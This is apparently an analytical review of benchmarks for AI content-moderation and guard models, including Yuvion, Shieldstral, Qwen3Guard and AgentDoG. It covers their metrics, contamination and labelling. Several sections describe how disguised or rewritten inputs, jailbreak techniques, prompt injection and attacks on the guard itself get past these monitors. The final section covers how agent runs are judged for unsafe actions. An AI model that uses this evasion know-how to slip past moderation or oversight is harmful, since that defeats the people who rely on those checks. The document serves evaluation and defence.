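In a separate group of tests covering 28 datasets, models only have to label prompts and chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. Yuvion-8B has an average F1 of 75.1 on these tests, compared with 70.6 for Qwen3-32B, a general model four times its size. It also wrongly flags fewer ordinary instructions, 0.29% compared with 2.91%.

The comparison with its own base model looks even better but is much harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B scores only 17.6 on the guard tests, so the reported gain is 57.5 points. Its F1 on prompts is 13, which means it caught about 7% of the harmful ones if nearly everything it flagged was harmful. A model that scores 69.9 on the public moderation sets must be able to recognise more harm than that. The same model also did badly in the YuFeng-XGuard tests unless it reasoned first. Most of the 57.5 points may therefore reflect how badly the base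 model responds to this type of prompt.

The developers then compare Yuvion with dedicated guard models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins. Some datasets appear twice, once with the chatbot's response and once without, for a total of 51 tests.

| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Yuvion-Guard-8B | 85.6% |
| Yuvion-32B | 71.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 64.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 58.2% |
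| Yuvion-8B | 54.1% |

Yuvion-8B ranks above WildGuard, ShieldGemma and both recent versions of Llama Guard, but below Qwen3Guard, a guard of the same size from the same company. The developers say it ranks below Qwen3Guard because it has to learn many jobs besides giving verdicts. Yuvion-Guard-8B, also known as YuFeng-XGuard, supports this explanation because it has the same number of parameters and concentrates on verdicts. However, its own developers drew up the test protocol.

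Win rates also leave out the size of each win. If guard A beats guard B by one point on nine tests and loses by 30 on the tenth, A has a win rate of 90% but a lower average score than B. All of the models in the ranking are guards, so it can't show how any of them would do against GPT-5.4.

### The in-house tests, and the guards that scored zero

Alibaba's in-house tests are closer to a moderator's daily work. Eleven "capability" tests cover tasks such as recognising political risk, insults and prohibited content. Five "business" tests copy whole jobs, such as reviewing users' posts. The developers built them from anonymised production data and checked them against real moderation decisions.

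| Model | Capability tests | Business tests | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuvion-32B | 85.8 | 86.3 | 86.1 |
| Yuvion-8B | 82.4 | 82.7 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 81.4 | 83.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.7 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.7 | 69.9 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.7 | 67.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Yuvion-8B beats Qwen3.5-9B, a newer general model of about the same size, by 11 points. This is the best evidence in the paper that specialised training makes a small model better at content moderation.

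Yuvion-8B has a higher average than GPT-5.4 in both groups of tests, but it leads on only 7 of the 16. Its largest leads are mostly on tests that depend on Alibaba's own rules. It scores 95.9 to GPT-5.4's 73.9 on reviewing users' posts, and 77.5 to 64.2 on recognising "redline" expressions. GPT-5.4 does better on multiple-choice questions about safety policy, on following moderation instructions and on recognising insults. This pattern suggests that Yuvion mainly learned Alibaba's rules in training. That is valuable to Alibaba, but another platform would have to train the model on its own rules to get the same benefit.

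A small model can beat a large one on one test and lose to it on another test of the same subject. Yuvion-8B beats GPT-5.4 by 96.7 to 77.5 on the capability test for pornographic text, but loses by 69.4 to 80.5 on the business test for pornography. The base model it was trained from scores 78.5 on the business test, and the developers don't explain the drop.

The two guard models, Qwen3Guard-8B and Llama Guard 4, have the strangest results. Both score 0.00 on all eleven capability tests, and neither scores above 0.03 out of 100 on any business test. The developers conclude that guard models lack the domain knowledge, understanding of policy and structured output that real moderation requires.

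Lack of ability alone is unlikely to explain these scores. One of the capability tests is multiple choice, so random guessing would get some answers right. A model that labelled every text an insult would get a macro F1 of about 33 on an evenly split test. Qwen3Guard-8B also has a higher win rate than Yuvion-8B in the same paper's guard tests, so it clearly can recognise harmful text.

A format mismatch is more likely. The in-house tests often require a fixed output, such as a label from Alibaba's list or a set of structured fields, and the scoring software reads only the required parts. Qwen3Guard answers with "Unsafe" and one of its built-in categories, whatever the question. If the test requires an option letter or the name of an Alibaba rule, the software has nothing to score. The developers publish none of the guards' raw answers, so this is an inference.

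If this is right, the zeros show only that these guards can't produce the output that Alibaba's systems require. That rules them out for an operator who needs names extracted from a document, but an operator who only needs to block or allow posts learns nothing from the zeros. A fairer test would convert "unsafe" into the required label wherever a task has only two answers.

### Shieldstral's tie with a model seven times its size

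*Shieldstral* compares Mistral's model only with other guards. It reports an average F1 of 84.9 for the model on text tests covering prompts, responses and many languages, the same as for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The ten other guards in the comparison have between 4 and 20 billion parameters, so even the largest is small by the standards of general models.

Mistral says that Shieldstral matches models "nearly 7×" its size. That ratio is correct for total parameters, but gpt-oss-safeguard-20b has only 3.6 billion active parameters, so it does little more computation per token than Shieldstral. It needs more memory, and it processes many more tokens per post because it writes out its reasoning. Shieldstral is cheaper to run mainly because it answers with a single token.

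The tie may also overstate how well Shieldstral compares with gpt-oss-safeguard. Mistral ran gpt-oss-safeguard at high reasoning effort, which lowered its average score in tests by Kazemi Rad and colleagues. Mistral used different test sets, so the same may not hold there, but it could easily have checked with a run at low effort. Mistral treats Qwen3Guard more fairly than Qwen does, because it averages the scores from the strict and loose modes instead of taking the better one.

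Shieldstral probably also benefited from familiarity with the labelling conventions of public datasets. Mistral kept all test samples out of the training data, but it wrote separate instructions for each public training dataset so that the model would learn how strict each one's labels are. This helps on public benchmarks with similar conventions, but it may help much less on a platform's own posts.

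### An independent comparison of 14 guards

Developers choose their own tests and the models they compare against, so outside comparisons are valuable if the set-up is sound. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, compares 14 open-source guard models on 79,331 texts, about 55% of which count as unsafe. The table shows some of the results, with false positive rates calculated from the published recall and precision.

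| Guard | Parameters | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 4 billion | 84% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8 billion | 77% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 74% | 33% |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 4 billion | 47% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 25% | 7% |

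Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. Qwen3Guard comes first, but it also flags almost half of the safe texts. If its third label, "controversial", counts as safe, it drops to tenth place. Even then, it catches nearly twice as much harmful text as gpt-oss-safeguard with about the same share of false alarms, so the smaller guard beats the larger one however that label is counted.

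The researchers conclude that larger guards are not safer. They found a correlation of 0.21 between size and recall, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 14 models. They tested no general models, and their largest guard has only 3.6 billion active parameters, so the result doesn't show whether small specialised models match large general ones.

Some of the guards also ran under unusual conditions. GuardReasoner, which its developers trained to reason before answering, had to reply with one word. DynaGuard judges text against supplied rules, but the paper doesn't mention giving it any. The paper also lists DynaGuard with 8 billion parameters in one place and names the 4-billion version in another. gpt-oss-safeguard needs a policy too, but it received one for each harm category, so a missing policy doesn't explain its low recall.

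The labels are a bigger problem. All of the safe texts and 73% of the unsafe ones come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings and their continuations. Its labels come from the Perspective API, an older moderation tool, rather than from people. Each toxicity score is the average of the opening's score and the continuation's, and a text counts as unsafe if its highest score is above 0.5. But the researchers say they tested only prompts. If an opening scores 0.2 and its continuation 0.9, the average is 0.55, so the text counts as unsafe, and a guard that sees only the harmless opening is marked wrong for passing it.

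About four fifths of the safe texts are also borderline, scoring between 0.3 and 0.5, so a guard slightly stricter than Perspective will flag many texts that the benchmark counts as false alarms. The benchmark therefore largely measures how closely each guard agrees with Perspective about mild toxicity.

The labels don't explain everything, however. gpt-oss-safeguard also caught only 36% of the texts from BeaverTails, which people labelled, but over 80% on two small sets of openly harmful requests. Mistral uses BeaverTails to test judgements of chatbot responses, so testing on prompts alone may again have left out part of the evidence.

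### Real posts from Bluesky

The best independent test against general models uses posts from the social network Bluesky. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected 4,000 posts with text and often images, in four equal groups:

- random posts, of which 2.7% were harmful
- posts that Bluesky's own system had labelled, of which 84% were harmful
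- unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, of which 35% were harmful
- posts from verified organisations, none of which were harmful.

Two of the researchers judged each post under Bluesky's label definitions, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.81). The models received a policy of about 3,000 words that covered the labels, the reasons behind them and detailed rules.

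The next table shows results on the random posts. The second and fourth columns of figures are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | F1 | F1 if half the posts were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 1.5% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 67% | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83% | 4.8% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 3.6% | 0.41 | 0.72 |
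| General Mistral model | 88% | 7.8% | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 50% | 6.5% | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Shieldstral (3 billion) | 96% | 33% | 0.13 | 0.84 |

The two specialised models, Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, have the lowest F1 scores. Llama Guard 4 misses half of the harmful posts and still raises more false alarms than Llama 4 Scout. When it uses its built-in taxonomy instead of Bluesky's policy, its F1 falls to 0.14 and it flags 15% of the posts from verified organisations. Shieldstral catches almost all harmful posts, but it also flags a third of the harmless ones, which is too many for any platform to use it for automatic blocking.

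How can the same model average 84.9 on Mistral's benchmarks and score 0.13 here? Much of the answer lies in how rare harmful posts are. If p is the share of harmful posts, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then:

F1 = 2pr ÷ (p + pr + (1 − p)f)

When p is 0.027, 97% of the posts are harmless, and the false alarms they produce outnumber the correct flags. When p is 0.5, the same recall and false positive rate give Shieldstral an F1 of 0.84, almost exactly its benchmark average, and put it ahead of Gemini 3.5. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts could therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from a live feed.

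Recall and false alarms also change with the difficulty of the posts, so the last column is only a rough guide. On the unlabelled look-alikes, about a third of which are harmful, Gemini 3.5 still leads Shieldstral by 0.83 to 0.67. The posts that Bluesky had already labelled are a poor test for comparing the models, because a model that flagged every one of them would have an F1 of 0.91. Shieldstral scores 0.91 on these posts, and the frontier models score 0.92.

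The recall figures are imprecise because the random group has only 27 harmful posts, so each one changes recall by about four points. The difference in false alarms is much more reliable because it is based on nearly a thousand harmless posts. Neither GPT-5.6 nor Gemini 3.5 comes close to Shieldstral's false alarm rate.

Shieldstral may have performed poorly because Mistral designed it to answer one narrow question at a time, which is very different from applying a 3,000-word policy. It also returns a score, so an operator could raise the threshold and give up some of its 96% recall for fewer false alarms. The published comparison doesn't show how much that would help.

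Majumdar and colleagues present both pairings as comparisons between a safety model and its base, which would show what the safety training changed. But other differences between the models could also have affected the results. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting parts out of Llama 4 Scout, and this pruning could have caused some of the damage. Mistral built Shieldstral on Ministral-3B, but the general Mistral models in the study's references are Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, and the reasoning model Magistral. If the study compared Shieldstral with one of those, the result reflects the difference in size as well as the effect of safety training.

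The study also found that adding detailed rules to the label definitions roughly halved the share of posts that general models flagged and raised their F1 by up to 25%. General models in Yuvion's public tests got only a short description of the labels, so those tests may underestimate those models. The Bluesky labels are limited because no professional moderators took part and the researchers judged each post without the conversation around it.

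### Newer general models

GPT-5.4, the most prominent rival in Yuvion's results, is no longer OpenAI's latest model, so beating it becomes weaker evidence with each release that Yuvion can match the latest general models. But newer general models are not always better moderators. On the random Bluesky posts, GPT-5.6 does worse than Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters. In Yuvion's in-house tests, Qwen3-Max has a combined score of 82.2, higher than the later Qwen3.5-Plus (75.7) and Qwen3.6-Plus (80.1). On the business test for pornography, Qwen3.5-Plus scores only 31.0, while the small Qwen3-8B scores 78.5.

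An operator therefore can't tell whether Yuvion-8B's narrow lead over GPT-5.4 would hold against a newer general model. Alibaba has published the weights of Yuvion-Guard-8B, and Majumdar and colleagues are releasing their posts to researchers, so a researcher could run that guard on the posts without images and compare its results directly with Gemini 3.5's.

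## Small against large when the inputs are built to evade detection

Someone whose post is blocked can reword it and try again. If a moderation model catches 95% of disguised posts and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If the model catches only 90%, the chance rises to 88%. People who learn from their failed attempts should do even better.

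A fixed test set of disguised posts measures only how many of those posts a model catches. Every model faces the same posts, so the comparison is fair and other people can repeat it. But developers can train on similar disguises, and the score doesn't show how hard it would be to find a new one. In a dynamic test, a program writes new versions of the posts to get past the model, which is closer to what the model will face in use. But the result then depends on the attacker as well as the model. If 20% of attacks succeed, the model may be strong or the rewriting program may be weak, so scores from different dynamic tests aren't comparable.

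### Yuvion on both kinds of test

Alibaba tested Yuvion both ways on the same five categories of risk: advertising that draws users to other platforms, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam and flooding. For the fixed sets, *Yuvion LLM* reports macro F1. For the dynamic test, it reports a combined score, for which lower is better:

combined score = bypass rate × preserved meaning

The bypass rate is the share of rewritten posts that the model lets through. A separate language model rates how much of the original meaning the rewrites keep. The score is the product of the two, so if 40% get through and they keep 0.7 of the meaning, the score is 28%.

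| Model | Fixed sets, without spam | Fixed sets, all five | Dynamic test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base of Yuvion-8B | 81.1 | 77.0 | 34.4 |
| Yuvion-8B | 93.1 | 82.8 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, base of Yuvion-32B | 84.1 | 82.4 | 27.7 |
| Yuvion-32B | 94.2 | 86.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 88.4 | 85.3 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.5 | 85.2 | 22.3 |

On the fixed sets, Yuvion-8B beats GPT-5.4 by 3.6 points when spam is excluded and loses by 2.4 points when it is included. In their headline chart, the developers leave spam out of the fixed average, because its labels are unclear, but keep it in the dynamic one. On the dynamic test, GPT-5.4 scores higher than Yuvion-8B either way, by 28.1 to 22.3 with spam and by 29.3 to 21.5 without it.

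Safety training made the small model harder to evade, closing about half of the gap between Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4 on the dynamic test. On the fixed sets without spam, the same training put Yuvion-8B ahead of GPT-5.4.

Size also matters more on the dynamic test. On the fixed test, excluding spam, moving from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B without safety training raises the score by 3 points, while safety training the 8-billion-parameter model raises it by 12. On the dynamic test, the larger size adds 6.7 points and the training adds 6.3, so Yuvion-8B scores about the same as Qwen3-32B, a general model four times its size. The developers also call Yuvion-8B comparable to Qwen3-Max, which scores nearly four points higher.

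Yuvion-32B has the best score, so being general is not enough to put a large model first. But the dynamic test doesn't support the company's best-known claim, which is about its 8-billion-parameter model.

The results by category show how completely the two tests disagree about Yuvion-8B and GPT-5.4.

| Category | Fixed: Yuvion-8B | Fixed: GPT-5.4 | Dynamic: Yuvion-8B | Dynamic: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
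| Advertising | 94.3 | 88.9 | 13.9 | 7.0 |
| Gambling and fraud | 95.3 | 90.5 | 48.3 | 38.5 |
| Abuse | 93.8 | 90.8 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| Pornography | 88.9 | 87.7 | 33.8 | 29.6 |
| Spam and flooding | 41.9 | 68.0 | 23.5 | 24.5 |

Yuvion-8B leads in four categories on the fixed sets but loses all four on the dynamic test. In the remaining category, spam, it does far worse than GPT-5.4 on the fixed set but slightly better on the dynamic test, where it has the best spam score of all six models.

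The spam result probably reflects a flaw in the combined score, which counts only violations that get through. Flagging harmless posts doesn't affect the score, so a model that flagged everything would get a perfect 0. On an evenly split fixed set, such a model would have a macro F1 of about 33, not far below Yuvion-8B's 41.9. Yuvion-8B may flag most posts that look like spam, including harmless ones, which would explain why it does badly on the fixed set and well on the dynamic test. The published figures aren't enough to confirm this. Over-flagging could also help GPT-5.4 in the other four categories, though its fixed-set scores of 88 to 91 there limit how much it could be over-flagging.

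The two tests differ in the kind of input they use, as well as in whether the inputs change. The headline chart labels both as adversarial, but the paper's appendix describes the fixed sets as standard violations with a clear meaning. The dynamic test starts from posts that real users had disguised and then rewrites them. Some of the reversal may therefore come from the disguises, and a fixed set of disguised posts might have shown it too.

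### How firm the dynamic scores are

Yuvion's developers give no sample sizes or margins of error for the dynamic test, which matter when models differ by only a few points. With 1,000 rewrites per model and a bypass rate of around 40%, the margin of error on the difference between two models would be about 3 points. GPT-5.4's lead over Yuvion-8B would then be real, but Yuvion-32B's lead over GPT-5.4 could be chance. With 200 rewrites per model, the margin would be nearly 7 points, and either lead could be chance.

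The paper also doesn't say whether every model faced the same rewrites. The developers tested only six models because the rewriting program was expensive to run, which suggests that they ran it separately against each one, since a shared set of rewrites would have cost little to reuse. Separate attacks are more realistic, but they would mean that each model was scored on different texts. If all the models faced the same rewrites, the test was a fixed set of machine-disguised texts.

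Very different models can also get the same combined score. A score of 28 could mean that 40% of the rewrites got through with 0.7 of their meaning, or 80% with 0.35. If the ratings run from 0 to 1, the bypass rate can't be lower than the combined score, so at least 48% of the gambling and fraud rewrites got past Yuvion-8B. If those rewrites kept 0.7 of their meaning, the bypass rate would be 69%.

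A language model rates meaning, and the choice of judge can change a result. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested whether seven chat models would comply with disguised harmful requests. According to a rule-based judge, 17% of attacks succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 41% against Llama 3.1 of the same size. According to a judge that assessed the content, the rates were 17% and 18%, so the apparent difference came from the first judge's errors.

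Larger models in the same study tended to resist attacks better, with a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. The study concludes that size does not reliably predict robustness because this correlation was not statistically significant, but seven models are too few to rule out a real effect.

### Guards on new prompts

Yuvion's dynamic test included no dedicated guard models. Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten such models in November 2025 for *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. He gave each guard the same 1,445 prompts, covering 21 attack categories. About 1,300 came from published datasets. The other 145 were new, and the guards were supposed to refuse 135 and allow 10. Accuracy on the new prompts has a margin of error of about 8 points.

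The table shows six of the guards. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores and are approximate, partly because the prompt counts in the paper's list of sources add up to 100 too many.

| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 91.0 | 33.8 | 91 | 30 |
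| WildGuard (7 billion) | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84 | 38 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8 billion) | 84.8 | 46.9 | 83 | 44 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 57.5 | 29.7 | 34 | 25 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5 billion) | 56.2 | 49.7 | 50 | 49 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 51.1 | 24.8 | 22 | 19 |

Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell by 57 points, the largest drop in the study. It went from best on the public prompts to the middle of the group on the new ones.

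Some of the published drops in accuracy come largely from a change in the mix of prompts rather than from worse detection of attacks. About 500 of the public prompts are ordinary harmless conversations, which most guards correctly allow, while almost all of the new prompts are labelled harmful. A guard that allows nearly everything will therefore lose accuracy on the new prompts even if it is equally bad at detecting attacks in both sets. This is close to what happens with Llama Guard 3, whose accuracy drops by 26 points while its detection of harmful prompts drops by only about 3. Qwen3Guard does get much worse at detecting harmful prompts, with its detection rate falling from about 91% to 30%.

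Young suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2, which has the smallest drop, may be a better choice for operators who expect new attacks. Its results hardly change because it was never very good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. It catches about half of the harmful prompts, new or old, and wrongly flags about a third of the harmless ones.

Two of the guards also sometimes answered the user instead of giving a verdict. Nemotron Safety Guard did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%, though these figures are approximate because they come from an automatic search for long, conversational outputs. Some of the answers contained the harmful material the guards were supposed to block. An operator can prevent most of the damage by holding back any message that doesn't get a valid verdict.

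### Contamination, or harder prompts?

A plausible reason for the fall in Qwen3Guard's score is test-set contamination, which means that the model had already seen the test items, or close copies of them, in training. The published prompts include jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules) collected in 2022 and 2023, so every guard developer could have trained on them. Young suspects contamination but acknowledges that his results can't prove it.

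The new prompts are also less direct than the public ones. Many of the public prompts are open requests for something harmful, while most of the new ones are framed as research, business or customer service. Even a guard that had never been trained on the public prompts would probably do worse on the new ones. To separate this effect from contamination, a tester would have to write new prompts that are as direct as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard still caught 90% of them, contamination could not be the main cause of its drop.

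The labels are also a problem. The prompts that guards were supposed to refuse seem to include a plea for a late refund after a death in the family and a question about how a company would detect a disinformation campaign. Few lists of harms cover either, so a guard that allows them may be following its own rules correctly. On the business-themed prompts, the ten guards together had an error rate of 97%. Disagreement between labellers and developers about what counts as harmful better explains why guards from different companies nearly all failed on the same new prompts. Memorised public prompts could explain high scores on old material, but not this shared failure. The labellers' close agreement with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89) doesn't show that the guards' developers share their standard.

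A more controlled test found a much smaller effect of familiarity. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a detector that reads a language model's internal states, using the test prompts that shared the least wording with the detector's training data and keeping only those whose attack types were absent from it. The detector's F1 fell by 2 to 3 points. F1 fell by a similar amount for guards that, according to the paper, had no overlap with that training data, which suggests that the selected prompts were a little harder. These prompts may still resemble the training data in other ways, because the training and test sets draw on the same collection of real conversations.

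Contamination can also occur without any copied prompts. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) used an uncensored Mistral model to write some of the harmful prompts in *BELLS-O*, an independent benchmark of moderation systems. A small general model from Mistral, with 3 billion parameters, caught about 97% of the harmful prompts and beat the other systems by a wide margin. After a model from another family paraphrased the machine-written prompts, the small Mistral model caught 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. Only about a third of the harmful prompts were paraphrased, so its detection rate on those probably fell by around 9 points. The small model seems to have recognised the related model's writing style. This could affect any test in which a language model writes the attacks, including Yuvion's, whose developers don't name the model that produced the rewrites.

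### Detectors and general models under the same attacks

*BELLS-O* also tests specialised systems and general models against the same attacks. On undisguised requests, the best systems of each type perform about equally well. Qwen3Guard-8B catches 94.9% of the harmful ones, and two general models, gpt-oss-120b and the 3-billion-parameter Ministral, don't differ significantly from it.

Waibl and colleagues built the disguised test by applying 13 techniques to 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests from their plain set. One group of techniques changes the characters or language, another uses psychological framing, and a third hides the request among other material. This produced 6,406 prompts, to which they added three other collections of jailbreaks. A harmless request in a suspicious form still counts as harmless, so the test penalises over-flagging, which Yuvion's combined score does not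 measure.

The table averages results over the four collections. The last column is the second minus the third, which would be zero for a system that flagged prompts at random.

| System | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard, a dedicated detector | 95.3 | 81.9 | 13.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 15.9 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4 | 12.5 | 73.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7 | 14.4 | 63.3 |
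| Ministral (14 billion) | 68.3 | 9.7 | 58.6 |
| Ministral (3 billion) | 74.4 | 29.3 | 45.1 |

Lakera Guard would have come first if the test had counted only missed attacks, as Yuvion's dynamic test does, but it also flags four out of five harmless prompts that merely look like jailbreaks. The median dedicated detector flags 50.4% of these harmless prompts, compared with 14.2% for the median general model. General models also have a higher median detection rate on three of the four collections. The researchers think the detectors respond to the form of an attack rather than to whether the request inside it is harmful.

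Within the same family, larger or newer general models mostly raise fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral catches fewer attacks than the 3-billion-parameter version but flags only a third as many harmless prompts.

An operator might have hoped for better results from small models, but these results don't settle how a good small guard would do. The researchers tested each specialised system only on its main job, so only five detectors built for jailbreaks or prompt injection faced the disguised prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, which did very well on the plain requests, was not among them. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), an earlier version of the benchmark, found that simply prompted general models consistently beat five commercial moderation systems. The newer results support that conclusion for jailbreaks but not for plain requests.

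Detectors did better at catching prompt injection. PIGuard detected 92.1% of these attacks and flagged only 0.3% of harmless texts, while no general model detected more than 69.2%. But the general models were told to look for harm, not planted instructions, so a better prompt might narrow the gap.

*BELLS-O* also uses fixed attacks and tests each system on them only once. It leaves out conversations that build up to a harmful request over several turns, and attacks that a program improves by trial and error. Even so, 17 of the 19 systems tested caught fewer than half of the prompts in the hardest category, a form of visual disguise.

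An average over many types of attack can also hide large differences between guards. *CourtGuard* (2026) tested four guards on prompts that people had labelled. On one type of attack, Llama Guard 3 was right 94% of the time and Llama Guard 4 was right 50% of the time. On another, Llama Guard 3 was right 37% of the time and Llama Guard 4 was right 82% of the time. An operator that knows how its users try to evade moderation should therefore give more weight to results on those types of attack than to the average.

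Guards do even worse when the attack targets the guard itself. *WARD* (2026) reports that such attacks greatly reduce the recall of existing guards.

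## Small against large at judging the actions of AI agents

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of an unsafe trajectory, or agent run, in which a user asks an AI agent to pay $150 to a supplier, Acme Vendor Solutions LLC. The agent looks the company up, finds a record with the right name and sends the money to the account listed there. Each step looks ordinary, but the account holder in the record is "Global Payouts Inc", so the money may well have gone to somebody else.

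To catch the mistake, a judge has to compare the payee in the request with the account holder in the tool's output, and notice that the agent paid without checking. In other runs, the judge also has to remember what earlier steps set up. In another example, an agent creates a support group and receives an ID that has nothing wrong with it at that point. Several steps later, the agent reuses the ID to remove a member, which also starts to unassign 14 open tickets.

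TS-Guard and StepGuard check each tool call before it runs. In most of the tests in this section, models judge a run after it has finished. That is too late to stop an action such as a payment, but the verdicts are still useful for audits and for choosing training data.

### How AgentDoG learned to judge whole runs

In January 2026, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released AgentDoG, a guard model for agent trajectories, in versions of 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters. *AgentDoG* (2026) counts a trajectory as unsafe if any step in it is unsafe, even if the final answer looks fine.

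They also label each unsafe run with the source of the risk (8 options), the agent's failure (14) and the resulting harm (10). In the Acme case, the source is corrupted tool feedback, the failure is not checking a tool's output, and the harm is financial. Older lists of agent risks often mixed these categories, for example by listing prompt injection, which is a source, next to unauthorised access, which is a result.

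The labels also drive the production of training data:

1. A program picks one option from each list and a set of tools, and decides whether the agent will handle the risk or fall for it.
2. A language model plans a task that uses those tools and marks the step where the risk will appear.
3. Other language-model components write the user's request, the agent's calls and the tools' replies. If the risk comes from a tool, they plant the false or malicious material in its reply at the marked step.
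4. From there, the simulated agent either notices the danger and deals with it or carries on.
5. Software checks the format of the run, and a language model checks that its content matches its labels.

The developers generated over 100,000 runs from a library of about 10,000 tools, and about 52% of what the pipeline produced passed the checks in step 5. They then trained AgentDoG with ordinary supervised fine-tuning to label each run "safe" or "unsafe".

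This method can produce many examples of rare risks because the label is chosen before the run is generated. But a language model generates the examples, so they may differ from the ways agents actually fail. A guard trained on them could learn patterns specific to that model along with the signs of danger.

### AgentDoG on shorter runs

The developers compared AgentDoG with general models and other guards on three tests. Other groups built R-Judge and ASSE-Safety, whose runs average about five turns and 470 tokens. The third test, the first version of ATBench, has 500 runs from AgentDoG's own pipeline, but they use a separate set of tools that AgentDoG had not seen in training. The table gives F1 scores.

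| Model | R-Judge | ASSE-Safety | ATBench, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG (4 billion) | 92.7 | 81.2 | 93.0 |
| AgentDoG (8 billion) | 82.5 | 83.4 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, base of the smaller one | 67.6 | 48.1 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.8 | 78.2 | 90.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 94.7 | 78.6 | 86.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 95.3 | 74.2 | 68.1 |
| ShieldAgent, an earlier agent guard (7 billion) | 84.6 | 82.9 | 70.9 |
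| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) | 63.2 | 41.2 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 9.0 | 25.1 | 19.5 |

Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 25 points on R-Judge and 33 on ASSE-Safety. The trained model matched the large general models on tests that its makers did not build, which is good evidence that a small model can judge an agent's actions in short runs.

The individual wins are less convincing. On R-Judge, AgentDoG-4B beats GPT-5.2 by about six runs out of 564, which could easily be chance, and both Gemini models beat AgentDoG-4B. The developers' best result on ASSE-Safety comes from the 8-billion-parameter version, which is only half a point ahead of ShieldAgent. That version does much worse than the 4-billion one on R-Judge, so no single version has both of the best scores.

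On ASSE-Safety, the 8-billion-parameter version of AgentDoG scores higher than Gemini-3-Pro on F1, 83.4 to 78.6, but its lead in accuracy is smaller, 81.1% to 78.5%. AgentDoG catches 87% of the unsafe runs and Gemini 73%, but the published scores imply that AgentDoG also flags about 26% of the safe runs, compared with about 14% for Gemini.

A newer base model also narrows the gap. Without special training, the general model Qwen3.5-4B has an F1 of 82.0 on R-Judge, about 14 points higher than the older Qwen3-4B. After Li and colleagues trained it on only 2,000 runs from an updated version of the pipeline, its F1 rose to 87.3.

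### Why ordinary guards do worse than general models

Guard models designed for chat do very badly at judging the actions of AI agents. Qwen3Guard catches 5.5% of the unsafe runs in R-Judge, and ShieldGemma catches 1% at both 9 and 27 billion parameters.

AgentDoG's developers offer two explanations. General models have had extensive training in following instructions, so they can keep to an unfamiliar task definition. Most guards learned from prompts and short conversations, not long records of tool calls.

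The instructions given to the guards probably contributed as well. In their later test, Li and colleagues used the guards' own templates, which they print. Llama Guard's template limits the verdict to the last message in the conversation, and Qwen3Guard's limits it to the assistant's last response. In the Acme run, the agent's last action is an ordinary payment. A guard that outputs "safe" may be right about that action and still be marked wrong, because the test's label covers the whole run. The scores show that an operator can't rely on an unmodified chat guard to monitor an agent, but they don't show how well the same guard would do if its template covered every step.

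### The longer test

Li and colleagues, who include some of AgentDoG's developers, published a larger version of ATBench in April 2026. It has 1,000 runs, 503 safe and 497 unsafe. Runs still have about nine turns, but their average length rose from 1,520 tokens to 3,950, more than eight times the length of a run in R-Judge.

Some of the new runs have delayed triggers. In the setup episode, the agent receives something harmless that it can use later, such as a permission or an ID. In the exploit episode, the danger comes from how the agent uses it. The safe version has the same history, but the agent refuses or checks first. A judge therefore can't rely on a suspicious-looking history and has to work out how the agent responded.

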